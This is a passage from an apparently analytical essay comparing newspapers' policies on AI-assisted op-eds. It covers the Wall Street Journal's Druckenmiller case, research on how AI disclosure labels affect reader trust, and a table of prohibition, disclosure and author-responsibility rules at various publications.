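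A ghostwriter differs from a chatbot in having agreed to give up the credit, while a chatbot can pass on the words of somebody who hasn't, as Kent discovered. Kennedy's own example of Joe Biden shows why this matters. In his 1988 presidential campaign, Biden could use his speechwriters' lines without trouble, but borrowing from the British politician Neil Kinnock forced him out of the race. A ghostwriter can also tell an editor where a claim came from. A good one will ask the client what he means. A chatbot may do that too, but it will just as readily produce 800 words from a one-line request.

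The cost of hiring a consultant also limits how many op-eds an executive sends out. With a chatbot, he or anyone else can produce a different one for every newspaper in the country in a morning. Michael Socolow, a media historian whom Kennedy quotes, says the Journal is devaluing its opinion section by making it "fungible", meaning that one piece could easily replace another.

However, AI's low cost is also the best argument for letting people use it. Helen Jung of *The Oregonian* told Nieman Lab that papers already publish op-eds that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and officials, so forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their writing with AI would be hard to justify. She still objects to AI generating the argument or the draft. Her position seems fairer than a rule that lets a bank president pay someone to rewrite his op-ed but stops a teller from using ChatGPT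 to edit hers.

Kennedy would require disclosure whenever a ghostwriter or AI wrote a chief executive's op-ed. He expects this to weaken the argument in readers' eyes, and thinks it should. Richard Tofel, whose newsletter Kennedy quotes, thinks readers roughly understand how officials' op-eds are produced. He therefore considers disclosure less important for those pieces, even when AI wrote them, as long as the editors know who or what did the writing.

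Tofel is probably right about presidents. But the reaction to Druckenmiller suggests that many readers don't yet assume the same about AI, so the Journal can't rely on them to know. Kennedy's rule would also apply equally to ghostwriters and chatbots, which answers Gigot's question about how they differ without anyone having to decide which is worse.

### Whether readers want to know

In 2024 Trusting News, a group that advises newsrooms, collected more than 6,000 survey responses through ten news organizations. About 94 percent of respondents wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. People who answer a newspaper's survey probably care more about journalism than most, so the share among the general public may well be lower.

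Disclosing AI use can reduce trust, though. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2024), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed real AI-generated news articles to nearly 1,500 Americans. People trusted the news less when it had an AI label, although they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The drop was mostly among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. Listing an article's sources largely removed the drop.

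Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a likely reason in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), which reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. Labeling a headline false had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the headline without human supervision.

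These results count against Gigot's first premise. If readers cared only about the content, a label about its origin would make no difference. But the experiments used news, and a reader who wants to know what Druckenmiller thinks of the bond market may care less about the label. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* reports that people in finance mostly discussed his criticism of Bessent, and some praised him for using AI. Sahm called the rebuke "the sickest burn of 2026" because Druckenmiller hadn't wasted his own time on it.

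Albergotti describes research from Michigan in which many people preferred AI text to human writing. Readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human texts until the researchers trained the models further on high-quality human prose. But people who enjoy an article may still want to know who wrote it.

Gigot doubts that disclosure would mean much, and asks whether editors would have to question every contributor about how they used a chatbot. He has a point about simple labels. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, tried a five-tier scale for rating AI use and came out as a "one", the tier for automation. He found this technically accurate but not very informative about what he does. A short description works better. Navaroli lists her uses of AI one by one in her *Columbia Journalism Review* column, and Dhawan proposes something similar for every op-ed,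 novel and college essay, as an addition to the bibliography.

In Druckenmiller's case, the Journal didn't need to question anyone, because he had already told a reporter about using AI. A sentence under the op-ed saying that he used AI to help write it and rejected many of its suggestions would have been accurate, as far as anyone knows, and would have avoided the assumption of full automation that Altay and Gilardi found.

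### Rules at other publications

Few other papers seem ready to follow the Journal. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers, and none of those who answered would accept AI-written op-eds, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. Editors with looser rules may have been less willing to answer. Abu-Fadel's article discloses its own use of AI. Its byline includes "The Copilot", and a note explains that AI drafted the text and human editors revised it. The article ends with a quote from a person called Fleischer, who is never introduced, an error that a human editor should have caught.

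Most of these publications prohibit AI writing, a few print it with a label, and the Journal's opinion section leaves the matter to the author.

| Publication | Approach | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, freelancers | Prohibition | No AI writing or editing, and no entering of drafts or notes; "high-level brainstorming" allowed |
| Financial Times | Prohibition | No AI in the writing process |
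| Washington Post, guest writers | Prohibition | Writers must declare that they used no AI or editing software |
| USA Today, op-eds | Prohibition | Basic spelling and grammar checks only |
| Los Angeles Times, op-eds | Partial prohibition | Research allowed, generated text forbidden |
| Current Affairs | Partial prohibition | AI allowed in the course of work, but not for writing or illustrating |
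| Washington Times, news | Disclosure | Some articles appear under an "AI News Desk" byline |
| Wall Street Journal, op-eds | Author responsibility | The argument must be the contributor's own; no disclosure required |

AllSides describes the byline at *The Washington Times*, which says editors review and approve all such articles. Ars Technica requires labels on AI material too, but it also strictly limits what reporters may do.

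The Washington Post's declaration also covers "editing software", which taken literally includes a word processor's spelling checker. Almost no writer could honestly sign that, so an editor learns little from a signature. The declaration did not prevent the publication of Schnell's column.

Christianity Today (2026) has clearer rules for its writers. They may not use AI to pitch, outline, argue or phrase their work. They also may not use Grammarly or Copilot in Microsoft Word, though old-fashioned spell-check is fine. The magazine says it can and will cancel a commission if it believes a writer has broken the policy. It also acknowledges that AI detectors make mistakes and promises to assume the best of its writers.

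*Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine, put its limits on AI into its union contract, according to *Current Affairs says it's banning AI* (Werdmuller, 2026). Management therefore can't drop them on its own. The Times Guild wants this kind of guarantee, and Marc Lacey has resisted it. A small magazine gives up less flexibility by agreeing to this than the Times would, since it hasn't built its own AI tools for thousands of pages of police records, as the Times has.

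The Australian news site Crikey has gone further than the *Financial Times* in enforcing its policy. It removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, Tobitt reports. Removing the articles makes sense if nobody can tell what the chatbot changed, but it also takes accurate work away from readers. Readers of Hausmann's column could see from the note what had happened and decide how much it mattered.

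Rules on AI writing are difficult to enforce. *The Denver Post* screens letters and columns with Grammarly's AI detector, yet its editorial pages editor, Megan Schrader, is certain that the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material. Jung has tried detectors and doesn't find them especially reliable. Before the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* closed its opinion section, a team of two there relied on "gut".

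A ban also discourages writers from admitting that they used AI. Druckenmiller could admit it because his editor didn't mind. A Times contributor who did so would probably lose the paper's work, so an editor learns less from a denial. When the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert denied using AI on his Times essay, he told Harrison Dupré that he was "fully aware" of the paper's rules, which a writer might say whether or not he had used it.

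The Times's policy is close to the strict end of these policies. It allows less than the Los Angeles Times's, because Times freelancers can't put their research documents into a chatbot, but slightly more than Christianity Today's, which doesn't let writers use AI even for a pitch. At least some Times contributors are also bound by contract. Spiers says hers expressly forbids AI "for any aspect of writing columns" for the paper, so for her the ban doesn't depend on the email's looser statement that the Times expects freelancers to follow its policy.

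The two papers also treat staff and outside writers in opposite ways. Gigot forbids his own writers to draft with AI but lets guests do it, because he pays his staff to write and wants guests for what they know. The Times forbids both groups to draft with AI, but lets its staff use it for editing and research. It denies those uses to freelancers, whose work it can't easily supervise. A retired general who writes poorly could therefore have a chatbot tidy his op-ed for the Journal, but for the Times he would have to submit his own draft and let an editor fix it.
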